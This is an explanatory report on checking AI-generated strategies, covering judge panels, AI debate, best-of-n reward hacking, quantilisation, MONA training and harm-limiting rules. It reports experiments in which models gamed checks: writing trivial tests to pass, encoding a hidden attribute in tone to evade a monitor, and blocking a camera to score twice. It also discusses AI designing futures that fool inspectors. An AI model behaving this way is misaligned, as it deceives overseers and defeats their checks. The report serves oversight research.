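Judges should commit to a verdict, a probability and their reasons before they see anyone else's. Otherwise they can influence each other so much that the panel is worth little more than one judge. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), three AI agents were worth 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters after twelve rounds of debate, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 when each revised its answer alone for the same number of rounds.

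In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) gave AI judges either a true or a false general belief about a scientific topic, showed them a debate, and then had them confer. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to agree, judges in the minority changed their answer 54 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for those in the majority. The panels' accuracy fell from 49 to 44 percent. Accuracy was low because the researchers had given about half the judges a false belief.

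The effect of discussion depended on whether the judges were copies of one model or different models. In panels of seven copies that did not have to agree, judges in the minority abandoned a correct answer 16.5 percent of the time and corrected a wrong one 8.6 percent of the time. In panels of seven different models, they abandoned a correct answer 11.1 percent of the time and corrected a wrong one 27.8 percent of the time, and accuracy rose from 58 to 64 percent. Increasing the panel from three judges to seven made no significant difference.

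Discussion can also add information. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), small groups of different models gave separate estimates and then talked until they agreed. In all four subject areas tested, combining the groups' answers was more accurate than pooling many more independent judgements from the same models. The gain may depend partly on whether agents voice their objections. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) uses a simple mathematical model in which the benefit of discussion depends on how often agents withhold disagreement and how accurate each one is alone.

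These results favour keeping the verdicts from both before and after discussion. The planner can collect the separate judgements, let a mixed panel discuss them without having to agree, and then compare the two sets. If five judges began split three to two and ended unanimous, the planner should report the change and which fact or argument persuaded the two. If none did, the original split is the better guide to how uncertain the judges are.

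### Debate between AI systems

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. The hope is that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, so a judge who could not find a flaw alone can recognise it once the opposing system points it out.

Carro and colleagues tested this with people who judged debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about unfamiliar technologies. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Accuracy did not improve when a single AI argued for one answer and the judge could ask it questions. The gain from debate is encouraging, but accuracy started below the 50 percent expected from guessing because about half the judges had been chosen for holding a false belief. The percentages suggest there were 92 judges, which would put the 95 percent interval for the final accuracy at about 47 to 68 percent, a range that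 still includes chance.

Results for weaker AI judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent but lowered that of Gemma, a small model, from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a reason for such differences. The study tested five pairs of models on programming tasks and visual puzzles. One model proposed an answer, a critic supported or attacked it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct.

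The critic helped in three of the five pairs, reducing the share of wrong answers that the judge approved by 7 to 10 percentage points. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims itself. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism without testing it. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

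A single independent critique gave almost all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. This is useful for a planner with limited time. However, it may not hold for strategies, because a judge can run a program to check whether it fails on a certain input but often can't check whether a rival will sell below cost.

A flaw can also be hard to find in a long argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes an argument that one debater has split into many smaller claims, exactly one of which is false. Both debaters may know that there is a mistake, but finding it could take more computation than either has. The second debater then cannot show the judge a specific error, and the judge may accept the false conclusion. The paper proposes having the second debater estimate how likely each claim is to be true, so that it doesn't have to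 find the false one.

If a campaign plan has 40 steps and each has an independent 98 percent chance of succeeding, all 40 will succeed only about 45 percent of the time. A critic who may give a probability for each step can show that the plan is more likely to fail than to succeed. A critic who has to name the faulty step can't show this, because every step looks sound.

Debaters can also cooperate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models work together to find exactly where they disagreed and examine the evidence on that point. Weaker models judging the results were right 62.1 percent of the time, compared with 49.2 percent after an ordinary debate.

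### What agreement and disagreement show

When two judges disagree about whether a plan will succeed, one of them is wrong, and their reasons may show what to check next. For example, two judges who disagree about whether a clinic's waiting room will fill may differ only on how many patients will respond to a reminder, which the clinic can measure.

In the two-judge example, 16 percent of the strategies that divide the judges would work, however many errors the judges share, because shared errors make splits rarer among good and bad strategies in the same proportion. Independent judges would split on 40 strategies out of 100, and judges with a correlation of 0.77 would split on about nine. The share of jointly approved strategies that would work ranges from 40 to 64 percent, depending on the correlation. A planner who doesn't know the correlation can therefore interpret a disagreement more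 safely than an agreement.

Unanimity is still some evidence that a verdict is correct. Kohli's nine judges were right in 90.9 percent of the cases on which they all agreed and 63.1 percent of the others. But when they all agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, compared with about 0.02 percent expected for nine independent judges of the same quality. Judges can agree because they have all left out the same thing, which is also why the second smart-home simulator matched the first.

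The size of a disagreement is a less dependable warning. In Epstein's panel, the gap between the most and least generous judges correlated at only 0.02 with whether the panel's outcome differed from the rulebook's. The judges could also have signalled doubt by answering "not sure", but none did in 1,511 rulings.

Measuring the correlation requires cases whose outcomes are known, and few planners have enough. Kohli's estimate of the effective number of judges stabilized after about 200 cases. With only 20 past strategies, if the measured correlation is 0.5, the true value could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. Even a good estimate can mislead. When Hossain and colleagues created cases in which one group of judges failed together, the correlation across the whole panel fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the estimated effective number of judges rose from 3.4 to 6.0, although the panel's majority decisions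 had become less reliable.

When there are few past cases, the checker can plant flaws in plans, as in red-teaming, and record which flaws each judge misses. Suppose two judges each miss four flaws out of ten. If their errors were independent, they would have about 1.6 misses in common on average. If they miss the same four, the second judge caught nothing in those plans that the first missed, and the planner should replace it with a person or a different kind of check.

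## Limiting the search for the best-scoring strategy

Most of the checks described so far can produce a score, such as a success rate in a simulator or a panel's average probability, and a generator can supply thousands of plans to score. The obvious way to choose among them is best-of-$n$ selection, generating $n$ candidates, scoring them all and keeping the highest-scoring one. A plan can come first because it is good or because the checker overrated it, and the checker's mistakes matter more as $n$ grows.

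### The winner's curse

Auctions have the same problem, which economists call the winner's curse. Each bidder estimates what an item is worth, and the highest bid tends to come from someone who estimated too high, so the winner tends to overpay.

Suppose the true quality $q$ of a generator's plans has a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The checker's score is $s=q+e$, where the error $e$ is independent of quality and varies just as much. Scores then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt2$, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score is about 3.5. Because quality and error contribute equally to the variation in scores, quality accounts on average for half of any score:

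$$E[q\mid s]=\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}\,s=\frac{s}{2}$$

The winner's true quality is therefore only about 1.8. It is still better than about 96 percent of the other plans, but half of its apparent advantage is error.

Here the curse makes the forecast too high but doesn't change which plan is chosen. A planner who knows how large the errors are can correct the forecast by halving every score, which leaves the same plan in first place. The choice gets worse when some scores are much less reliable than others. Suppose the checker also has a fault that gives one plan in 1,000 the maximum score, whatever its quality.

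| Candidates | Winning score without the fault | Winner's true quality without the fault | Winner's true quality with the fault |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

The chance that at least one candidate has a faulty score is about 10 percent with 100 candidates and 63 percent with 1,000. A candidate with a faulty score always wins, and its true quality is average. Overoptimisation means selecting so hard on a score that true quality levels off or declines. In this example, it begins somewhere between 100 and 200 candidates.

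### Heavy-tailed errors

Whether a longer search eventually does harm depends on how common extreme scoring errors are. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) works this out for plans whose quality has an upper limit and whose errors are independent of quality. An extremely high score can come from a good plan with a moderate error or from an ordinary plan with an enormous one. If errors are normally distributed, enormous ones are so rare that the high score most likely comes from a good plan, and the quality of the top-scoring plan approaches the best possible as the search grows. If errors follow a Laplace distribution, which produces extreme values more often, quality levels off.

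If the errors have even heavier tails, as in Student's t distribution, an enormous error is almost as likely as a slightly smaller one, so an extreme score contains almost no information about quality. As the search grows, the winner becomes no better on average than a plan picked at random.

Gui and colleagues simulated searches of up to 512 candidates. With the heavier-tailed errors, quality rose and then fell as the search grew, and a stronger correlation between score and quality only delayed and softened the fall. With errors from a t distribution close to normal (30 degrees of freedom), quality was still rising at 512 candidates, although in theory it must eventually return to average. A planner who sees steady improvement up to 500 candidates therefore can't assume that it will continue to 5,000.

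Choosing the highest-scoring plan can be worse than choosing at random if the checker's errors are largest for bad plans. Suppose half the plans are sound, with a quality of 1 and a typical scoring error of 0.5, and half are vague, with a quality of −1 and a typical error of 3. A random choice has an average quality of 0. But the highest of 100 scores will almost always belong to a vague plan, because only vague plans have errors large enough to produce the top score, so the chosen plan's average quality will be about −1. Written strategies may well have this problem, since a vague plan leaves more for a judge to guess.

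### Estimating where to stop

The main theoretical result on this pattern comes from Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. "Reward hacking" means getting a high score without the quality that the score should measure, and "inference-time" means that the selection happens while a finished model is in use. The analysis first replaces each score with its percentile $u$, from 0 to 1. If $Q(u)$ is the average true quality of plans at that percentile, the winner's average quality is

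$$V(n)=\int_0^1 Q(u)\,n\,u^{n-1}\,du$$

As $n$ grows, the factor $n\,u^{n-1}$ moves almost all the weight to the top percentiles. The theorem requires that true quality is bounded and that tighter selection always shifts the choice towards higher scores in a regular way, which best-of-n does. Average true quality then changes direction at most once, so it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. It rises and then falls when the score is a good guide over most of its range but misleading at the top. The first few candidates help to avoid poor plans, but later ones increasingly add plans that the checker has overrated.

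Khalaf and colleagues call reward hacking inevitable, but their theorem also allows quality to improve steadily. They state the theorem for any bounded measure of quality, which is too broad. Gui and colleagues show that $V(n)$ has no more turning points than $Q(u)$, so $V(n)$ has a single peak when $Q(u)$ does. If quality rises, falls and rises again across the percentiles, the first peak may not be the best place to stop.

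HedgeTune, Khalaf and colleagues' method for finding the peak, looks for the $n$ at which a slightly longer search makes no difference:

$$\int_0^1 Q(u)\,(1+n\ln u)\,u^{n-1}\,du=0$$

For $n=100$, the term $1+n\ln u$ is positive only above the 99th percentile, so the method compares the quality of the top 1 percent of plans with that of the plans just below them.

This calculation needs both the scores and the true quality of a set of candidates. Khalaf and colleagues had both because they used a larger AI model as a substitute for ground truth, and it scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. In a simpler test, they took 60,000 answers to one prompt and made the checker's scores misleading for only the top 5 percent. With about 50 or more candidates, a tuned form of selection achieved about 10 percent more true quality than best-of-n.

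A planner may know the results of only 20 past strategies. If these are a random sample, there is an 82 percent chance that none is in the top 1 percent of scores, so they provide almost no evidence about choosing the highest-scoring of 100. Scarce trials are better used on high-scoring strategies. For example, the planner could try 15 from the top 1 percent and 15 from between the 90th and 95th percentiles. If 5 of the first group and 12 of the second succeed, the highest scores are probably misleading. If 8 and 10 succeed, the difference could easily be due to chance.

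Khalaf and colleagues suggest using a stronger, more expensive AI judge when true scores are unavailable. But if that judge overrates the same plans as the original judge, HedgeTune will set the search limit too high.

Overoptimisation isn't universal. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of a task and a learned checker, using existing sets of 32 answers per question. The highest-scoring eighth of answers was worse than average in only six combinations, all of which involved writing code. With one of these six checkers, accuracy peaked at two candidates and was 5.9 percentage points lower at 32. With three others, any selection reduced accuracy, by between 8 and 17 points at 32 candidates. They then set a limit on the number of candidates using half the questions and tested it on the other half. The limit raised accuracy by 9.2 points in the six bad cases, but by less than one point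 on average across all 65. Searches of thousands of candidates could fail more often.

### Searching with a flawed simulator

Strategies can profit from a simulator's errors. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how this changes with the length of the search. At each decision, an AI model proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements for a simulated robot arm. A second simulator predicted the result of each sequence and scored it for progress and safety. The researchers deliberately added errors to this second simulator, such as making the arm respond too strongly to commands.

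Across 60 tasks, searching still helped on average. Choosing from 75 candidates instead of taking the first raised the share of tasks completed safely from 43.8 to 47.0 percent. With an accurate simulator, it rose to 49.8 percent, so the simulator's errors eliminated about half of the possible gain. In one group of tasks near simulated human hands, safe completion fell from 82 percent with 30 candidates to 70 percent with 75, and safety violations rose from 10 to 18 percent. Khattar and colleagues picked out this group because it showed the effect strongly, and each of its figures comes from only 50 runs.

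Even with a rule that rejected every action the simulator predicted to be unsafe, the number of decisions that led to an unsafe action rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75. Each of these actions looked safe in the flawed simulator, so no stricter rule based on the same predictions could have caught them.

### Four ways to limit the search

| Remedy | How it chooses | What the planner needs | Main cost |
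|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer candidates | Best score among a small $n$ | Known outcomes for high-scoring plans | Misses good plans that a longer search would find |
| Soft selection | At random, favouring high scores | Known outcomes, to set how strongly to favour them | Sometimes picks a plainly worse plan |
| Pessimistic selection | Highest score after a deduction for uncertainty | Examples of typical plans | Rejects good plans that are unusual |
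| Quantilisation | At random from the top fraction $q$ | A trusted source of plans | Rarely picks the very best plan |

Using fewer candidates is the simplest remedy and a surprisingly strong one, though the right number is hard to find. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, measure success by how often the chosen candidate beats a random one. They prove that best-of-n with the right $n$ is close to the best possible guarantee for any method that only draws candidates and looks at their scores.

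Soft selection keeps all the candidates but gives each a chance of winning:

$$P(\text{choose } i)=\frac{e^{\lambda s_i}}{\sum_j e^{\lambda s_j}}$$

If three plans score 2, 1 and 0 and $\lambda=1$, their chances of being chosen are about 67, 24 and 9 percent. With $\lambda=3$, the first plan's chance is 95 percent. A plan with an absurdly high score would still be chosen almost every time, so it is safer to apply the formula to percentiles, as HedgeTune does. In the robot experiment, the best settings of soft selection raised the rate of safe completion from 48.7 to 53.0 percent for one simulator error and from 47.8 to 52.2 percent for another, but only from 44.5 to 45.8 percent for a third. These gains may be slightly too high, because Khattar and colleagues picked the best of several settings using the same runs they report.

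### Penalising unfamiliar candidates

Pessimistic selection ranks plans by a cautious estimate of quality instead of the most likely one. If one plan scores 80, give or take 20, and another scores 70, give or take 5, their cautious estimates are 60 and 65, so the second plan ranks higher. Halving every score would leave the first plan ahead.

The hard part is knowing how uncertain each score is. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, use unfamiliarity as a substitute. They train a small network $P$ to predict how the checker represents an answer internally, $T$, using only typical answers. The network predicts badly when an answer is unlike those it trained on, and its error becomes a deduction from the checker's score $\hat r$:

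$$\hat r_{\text{cautious}}(y)=\hat r(y)-\lambda\,\lVert P(y)-T(y)\rVert^2$$

They tested this on a small language model's answers to three sets of reasoning problems. Each entry gives the highest accuracy reached with any number of candidates, then the accuracy with 512 candidates.

| Problems | Score only | Score minus penalty | Penalty only |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
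| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The penalty prevented most of the loss on GSM8K and reduced it on the other two. But on those two, ignoring the checker's score and choosing the most typical answer worked even better. The score was evidently a poor guide there, so the results are less informative about how to combine a penalty with a useful score.

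A generator's typical strategy may be mediocre, even though typical answers to a mathematics problem are often right. If most of its booking plans for a clinic ignore the effect of reminders on attendance, the penalty on unusual plans will favour those that make this mistake. It will also lower the score of a strategy that works because rivals have never seen anything like it. A planner can set aside a few high-scoring but unfamiliar plans for closer checking, so that the penalty doesn't remove them unnoticed.

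### Quantilisation

Quantilisation limits harm even when nobody knows where the checker is wrong. Jessica Taylor proposed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The abstract in MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an AI system tasked with making money on the stock market, which may cause a crash because its goal doesn't mention crashes.

A quantiliser starts from a trusted distribution $D$, such as the plans that experienced staff would write. It ranks them by score and picks at random from the top fraction $q$, keeping their relative probabilities. No plan $a$ can then become more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was before. If $c(a)\ge 0$ is the harm that a plan would do, this limits the expected harm:

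$$E_{\text{quantiliser}}[c]=\sum_a P_q(a)\,c(a)\le\sum_a\frac{D(a)}{q}\,c(a)=\frac{E_D[c]}{q}$$

If one staff plan in 1,000 would cause a disaster, choosing at random from the highest-scoring tenth raises the risk to at most one in 100. Choosing from the top hundredth could raise it to one in ten, and every plan in the top thousandth could be disastrous. These limits hold even if every disastrous plan has a very high score.

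Best-of-$n$ similarly makes a plan at most $n$ times as likely as before, because the plan can win only if it is among the $n$ candidates. By this measure, choosing from the top tenth is therefore as safe as taking the best of ten. It also finds better plans, with an average quality of 1.24 instead of 1.09 in the example with normal errors, but it requires examining more candidates. Sriraman and Block prove that the accuracy of a closely related method does not get worse as the number of candidates grows, because the fraction $q$ stays fixed.

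With the faulty checker, choosing from the top hundredth of plans gives an average quality of about 1.7, however many plans the generator writes, while best-of-n peaked at about 1.6 and then fell to zero. The planner still has to choose $q$ sensibly, because the top thousandth contains only plans with faulty scores, and choosing from it also gives an average quality of zero.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proves that without assumptions about which scores are wrong, no method can do much better in the worst case than the worst possible method. Quantilisation, which chooses at random among plans that score above a threshold, helps if plans that deserve high scores greatly outnumber those that get them by mistake. If 200 plans score above 80 and five of them do so through errors, a random choice among the 200 picks one of the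 five 2.5 percent of the time, whereas choosing the top-scoring plan could pick one every time.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, points out that the guarantee also requires a limit on how much benefit can come from effects the score leaves out. Without it, a few staff plans with huge unmeasured benefits could make the average look acceptable although most of the top-scoring plans do harm. Carey tested quantilisers on a hill-climbing car, a hopping robot and a pinball game, each with a deliberately misleading score. In all three, they did better than programs that simply maximised the score. They clearly beat imitation of the human players only for the robot, and did somewhat worse in the other two. The guarantee applied only in pinball, and even there the quantiliser had to learn from 380 recorded games.

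An AI generator's own plans are usually not a trusted distribution. If 5 percent of them would be disastrous, up to half of the top-scoring tenth could be. The rule of choosing from the top tenth also has to apply to whole plans, because applying it separately at each of ten steps could make some plans $10^{10}$ times as likely as before.

Limiting the search sacrifices the most plan quality when the checker is good. If the scores were perfect, the best of 100 plans would have an average quality of 2.5, while a random plan from the top tenth would average about 1.75. If only one plan in 1,000 would win a war and the checker correctly ranked it first, a quantiliser with $q=0.1$ would choose it only 1 percent of the time.

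### Training a generator on approval

Training a generator on a checker's approval also selects for high scores, and the effect compounds with each round. Suppose developers repeatedly keep the top-scoring tenth of a generator's plans and train the generator to produce plans like those. If training reproduces the selected plans perfectly, the second round selects the top hundredth of the original plans and the sixth selects the top millionth. With the faulty checker, the share of plans with faulty scores rises from 0.1 percent to 1 percent after one round, 10 percent after two and 100 percent after three. Asking for only one plan then gives no protection, because training has already done the selecting.

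Such training also makes a judge's past error rates outdated, because the generator learns what the judge approves. Users should remeasure the judge's errors after each round of training, preferably on strategies whose outcomes the generator has never received as feedback. They should also compare the trained generator's plans with earlier ones, since higher scores without better outcomes are the clearest sign of overoptimisation.

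### Plans that only look good

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, applied this reasoning to an extreme case in a 2014 thought experiment. A malicious AI has to design possible futures for people to inspect, and they will bring about any future they approve. Even their most careful inspection methods are much simpler than a whole future world, so the AI can design a future that passes every inspection while hiding terrible suffering. Armstrong calls such a future a siren world.

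Armstrong then drops the malicious AI from the argument. If a bad world can be disguised as a good one, an unlimited search for the future that best passes inspection can find it without anyone intending to deceive. Armstrong argues that the highest score will probably go to what he calls a marketing world, in which everything serves to impress the inspector. This holds even if good worlds are simpler than disguised bad ones and therefore more common among those that pass. A truly good world scores lower than a marketing world because its inhabitants spend their time living well instead of displaying their happiness. Adding a second inspection doesn't help, since the search then finds worlds that impress both inspectors.

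He suggests searching less. People could choose at random among futures that seem acceptable, or take the first acceptable one. They could also consider only the outcomes of 25 important yes-or-no decisions, which gives about 34 million futures. Few of these should be marketing worlds, because they result from ordinary decisions and nobody designed them to impress. This would fail if one of the decisions switched on an AI that tries to impress inspectors.

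The argument shows that an unlimited search is dangerous when inspection is imperfect, but not how long a search must be before the danger is serious. Gui and colleagues' results suggest that 32 candidates are usually safe for questions with definite answers. Choosing at random among plans that look acceptable works only if most of them are acceptable, which is unlikely when few of the generator's plans would work.

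### Rewarding single steps by foresight

Another approach is to change what a generator learns from. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours actions that lead to high rewards later, even if nobody understands why they work. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose rewarding each step separately. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. At step $i$, in situation $s_i$, the program learns to choose the action $a$ that maximises

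$$r^{I}(s_i,a)+r^{A}(s_i,a)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The program can still learn long plans, but only by taking steps whose value the overseer can foresee.

For example, a booking system might start recording missed appointments as "rescheduled" and later report fewer missed appointments. Ordinary training would reinforce the relabeling because it leads to a better final figure. Under MONA, the system gets credit for the relabeling only if the overseer thinks it will help the clinic.

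Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests that almost any program would pass. It earned a higher measured reward than the model trained with MONA, but its programs did worse on separate, thorough tests.

In the second setting, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time and cash flow did so 70 percent of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. It described an English applicant more negatively than a Welsh one with identical finances, and a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality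 did not detect this. The model trained with MONA did about as well as possible without using nationality. In the third setting, a program in a simple grid world had to push one block into a hole, and it learned to block a camera so that it could score twice, which MONA also prevented.

The protection disappeared when approval depended on results. In the loan task, the researchers had a fixed copy of the model make the decision from each summary, then used the outcome as the approval. The program went back to hiding nationality in the tone, because this influenced the copy's decision. Training a generator on a simulator's results for the rest of its plan would therefore lose most of the benefit. Planners can still use simulators and trials to check a finished strategy, as long as they don't use those results as the approval in training.

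MONA can also rule out good strategies. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled experts but turned out to be brilliant, which an overseer would probably not have approved in advance. They recommend against using MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose failures people could usually detect and correct. The experiments used a small, now old model, and two of the three settings had only two steps. MONA also removes only the incentive that training creates, so a model that has learned deception some other way may continue to deceive.

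MONA's most serious limit for strategies is that it does not prevent deception within a single step. If a generator writes a complete campaign plan and an overseer rates it, the whole plan is one step, and the generator can still learn to write plans that merely look good. Farquhar and colleagues advise making steps small enough for the overseer to judge accurately. But the effect of one step in a strategy often depends on the others. For example, appointment reminders can make a clinic's overbooking harmful, and an overseer who judges each step alone may approve both.

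## Deciding whether to act and trying a strategy in stages

After the earlier checks, a planner has an estimated chance that the strategy will fail and a list of questions that nobody could settle. How low that chance must be before acting depends on how much harm a failure would do, whether anyone could reverse it, and how bad the consequences of doing nothing would be.

### How sure a planner needs to be

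Suppose a strategy brings a benefit $B$ if it works and does harm $H$ if it fails, while doing nothing costs $N$, all in the same units. If the chance of failure is $p$, acting has a better average result than doing nothing when

$$(1-p)B-pH>-N,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p<\frac{B+N}{B+H}$$

| Situation | Benefit | Harm | Cost of doing nothing | Act if the chance of failure is below |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
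| Failure does lasting harm | 10 | 90 | 0 | 10% |
| Failure does far more harm | 10 | 990 | 0 | 1% |
| Doing nothing is costly too | 10 | 90 | 20 | 30% |
| The planner can reverse the step early | 10 | 10 | 0 | 50% |

Average outcomes are a useful guide for decisions that people make often and can recover from. A company that accepts a 1 percent chance of ruin in each of 100 decisions has a 63 percent chance of ruin overall. A planner therefore needs to limit the total risk of irreparable harm as well as the risk at each step.

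Utah applies similar reasoning to tests of medical AI. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the state is less willing to allow a test when a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo. The state's prescribing pilots have so far excluded controlled substances, emergency care and patients whose condition is unstable.

Refusing to act can itself cause the harm. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, give the example of an AI system that declines to steer a car heading for an obstacle. They pair a monitor, which predicts whether an action will lead to failure, with a fallback that replaces the action. The monitor estimates

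$$V=\max_{\pi}\ \min_{t}\ \ell(s_t)$$

where $\ell(s_t)$ is the distance from failure at time $t$ and $\pi$ is any way of continuing. If failure means that a bank balance falls below a person's living costs, $\ell$ is the balance minus those costs. A negative $V$ means that failure is already unavoidable. In simulated driving and online shopping, this approach balanced safety and performance better than blocking actions did. A planner can apply the same test before each step of a strategy, by checking that some way of avoiding disaster would remain after it. A company that rents a shop for a month keeps such an option, but one that signs a ten-year lease may not.

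### The cautious harm rule

The estimate of $p$ is often an average that hides a disagreement between theories. Suppose one theory of how a strategy will turn out has 90 percent of the weight and predicts a 1 percent chance of harm, while another has 10 percent of the weight and predicts a 40 percent chance. The average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 40 = 4.9 percent, so a planner with a limit of 5 percent would go ahead. But if the second theory is true, the risk is eight times the limit.

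Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose judging an action by the highest chance of harm under any theory that still fits the evidence well enough. They rank the theories by weight, which rises when a theory predicts the observations well. Theory $i$ counts if its weight $w_i$ is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and every theory ranked above it:

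$$w_i\ge\alpha\sum_{j\le i}w_j$$

The rule protects the planner only if $\alpha$ is low enough. With $\alpha=0.05$, the rule includes both theories in the example and gives 40 percent, so the planner rejects the action. With $\alpha=0.2$, it excludes the second theory and gives 1 percent, which is less cautious than the average.

The theorem shows how low $\alpha$ must be. Let $P^*$ be the weight that the true theory had before any evidence arrived. The chance that its weight ever falls below $\delta P^*$ is at most $\delta$. So if $\alpha<\delta P^*$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the rule always keeps the true theory under consideration and never underestimates the true chance of harm from any action. If the true theory started with 20 percent of the weight, a 95 percent guarantee requires $\alpha$ below 0.01. But the planner has to guess $P^*$, because the planner doesn't know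 which theory is true.

This result assumes that the list of theories includes the true one and gives it a weight above zero. It doesn't require independent observations, which is useful because a strategy changes what people observe. A simpler rule in the paper, which does require them, selects the theory with the largest product of weight and predicted harm. Here that is again the second theory (0.04 against 0.009). This rule's guarantee holds only after enough data, and the theorem doesn't give an amount.

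Bengio and colleagues tested the rules over 10,000 games, each up to 25 turns long, on a simulated slot machine with ten levers. The rewards depended on ten hidden yes-or-no values, which gave 1,024 theories. The machine exploded if a reward was too high, so the levers with the highest rewards were also the most dangerous. A very low $\alpha$ blocked almost every action, which prevented explosions but earned little reward. A value near 1 blocked few actions and led to frequent explosions. At intermediate values, the cautious rule did about as well as averaging, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

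The experiment therefore shows the trade-off but no clear advantage over averaging. With 1,024 equally weighted theories, a 95 percent guarantee would need $\alpha$ below about 0.00005, so even very unlikely theories could block an action. A checker given the true theory still had many explosions when it allowed a 10 percent risk per turn, because 25 turns at that risk give a 93 percent chance of at least one explosion.

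### When the true theory is missing

The guarantee fails if the true theory isn't on the list. Bengio and colleagues show this with a fair coin and two wrong theories, one that puts the chance of heads at 80 percent and another that puts it at 20 percent. If both theories start with equal weight, 55 heads and 45 tails make the first one $4^{10}$, or about a million, times as likely as the second. If tails means harm, the cautious rule will then usually give a risk estimate of 20 percent when the true risk is 50 percent. More tosses don't help, because nearly all the weight keeps shifting from one wrong theory to the other.

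The clinic could make the same mistake. It might consider only two theories, that reminders halve missed appointments or that they do nothing. More attendance records would change how likely each theory seems, but would not add the possibility that patients leave because the waiting room is full.

Later designs reduce some of the danger without removing this assumption. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent that earns rewards between 0 and 1 but treats a reward of $-L$ as possible. After a long run of good results, it has little to gain from a new scheme and much to lose. When the agent's expected value falls to −1 or below, a trusted mentor takes over. If $L$ is 100 and the agent otherwise expects 0.9, a 2 percent chance of receiving $-L$ is enough to trigger the handover (0.98 × 0.9 − 0.02 × 100 ≈ −1.1).

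The mentor only has to know one safe action, which is easier than recognising every dangerous one. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent never causes a simple kind of unprecedented event before a mentor does. But they too assume that the true environment is among those the agent considers, and their idealised agent cannot be computed exactly.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes blocking an action when it raises the odds of harm too far above the odds if the system abstains. This rule accounts for the risk of doing nothing, but its results depend on measuring risk in odds. Raising a risk from 4 to 5 percent multiplies the odds by 1.26, while raising it from 0.01 to 1 percent multiplies them by 101, although both add about one percentage point. The proofs do not establish whether the data contain enough information to recognise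 the relevant hazards.

Such guardrails have had mixed results in tests on current AI agents. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had AI models forecast the consequences of an agent's actions and blocked the actions that looked dangerous. In digital office work, the safety scores of all four agents rose by 3 to 10 points out of 100. In simulated household tasks, the share of runs confirmed as both successful and safe rose for one agent and fell for three. When the researchers reversed the content of the forecasts for one agent, its safety score was 90, compared with 85 with the real forecasts, but its task completion fell from 82 to 14. An agent that completes few tasks has few opportunities to break a rule, so a safety score means little without a measure of task completion.

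### Running a trial in stages

When the list of theories may be incomplete, a planner can still limit the harm any one step could do. In a staged trial, the planner starts with small, reversible steps and compares the results with the predictions already written into the plan. The clinic could first send reminders while keeping its usual bookings, then take 44 bookings on a few randomly chosen days, and only then take 44 every day.

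The fallback has to work as soon as trouble appears. If the clinic books patients six weeks ahead, extra patients will keep arriving for six weeks after it abandons the plan. It could avoid this by adding the extra bookings only a few days in advance.

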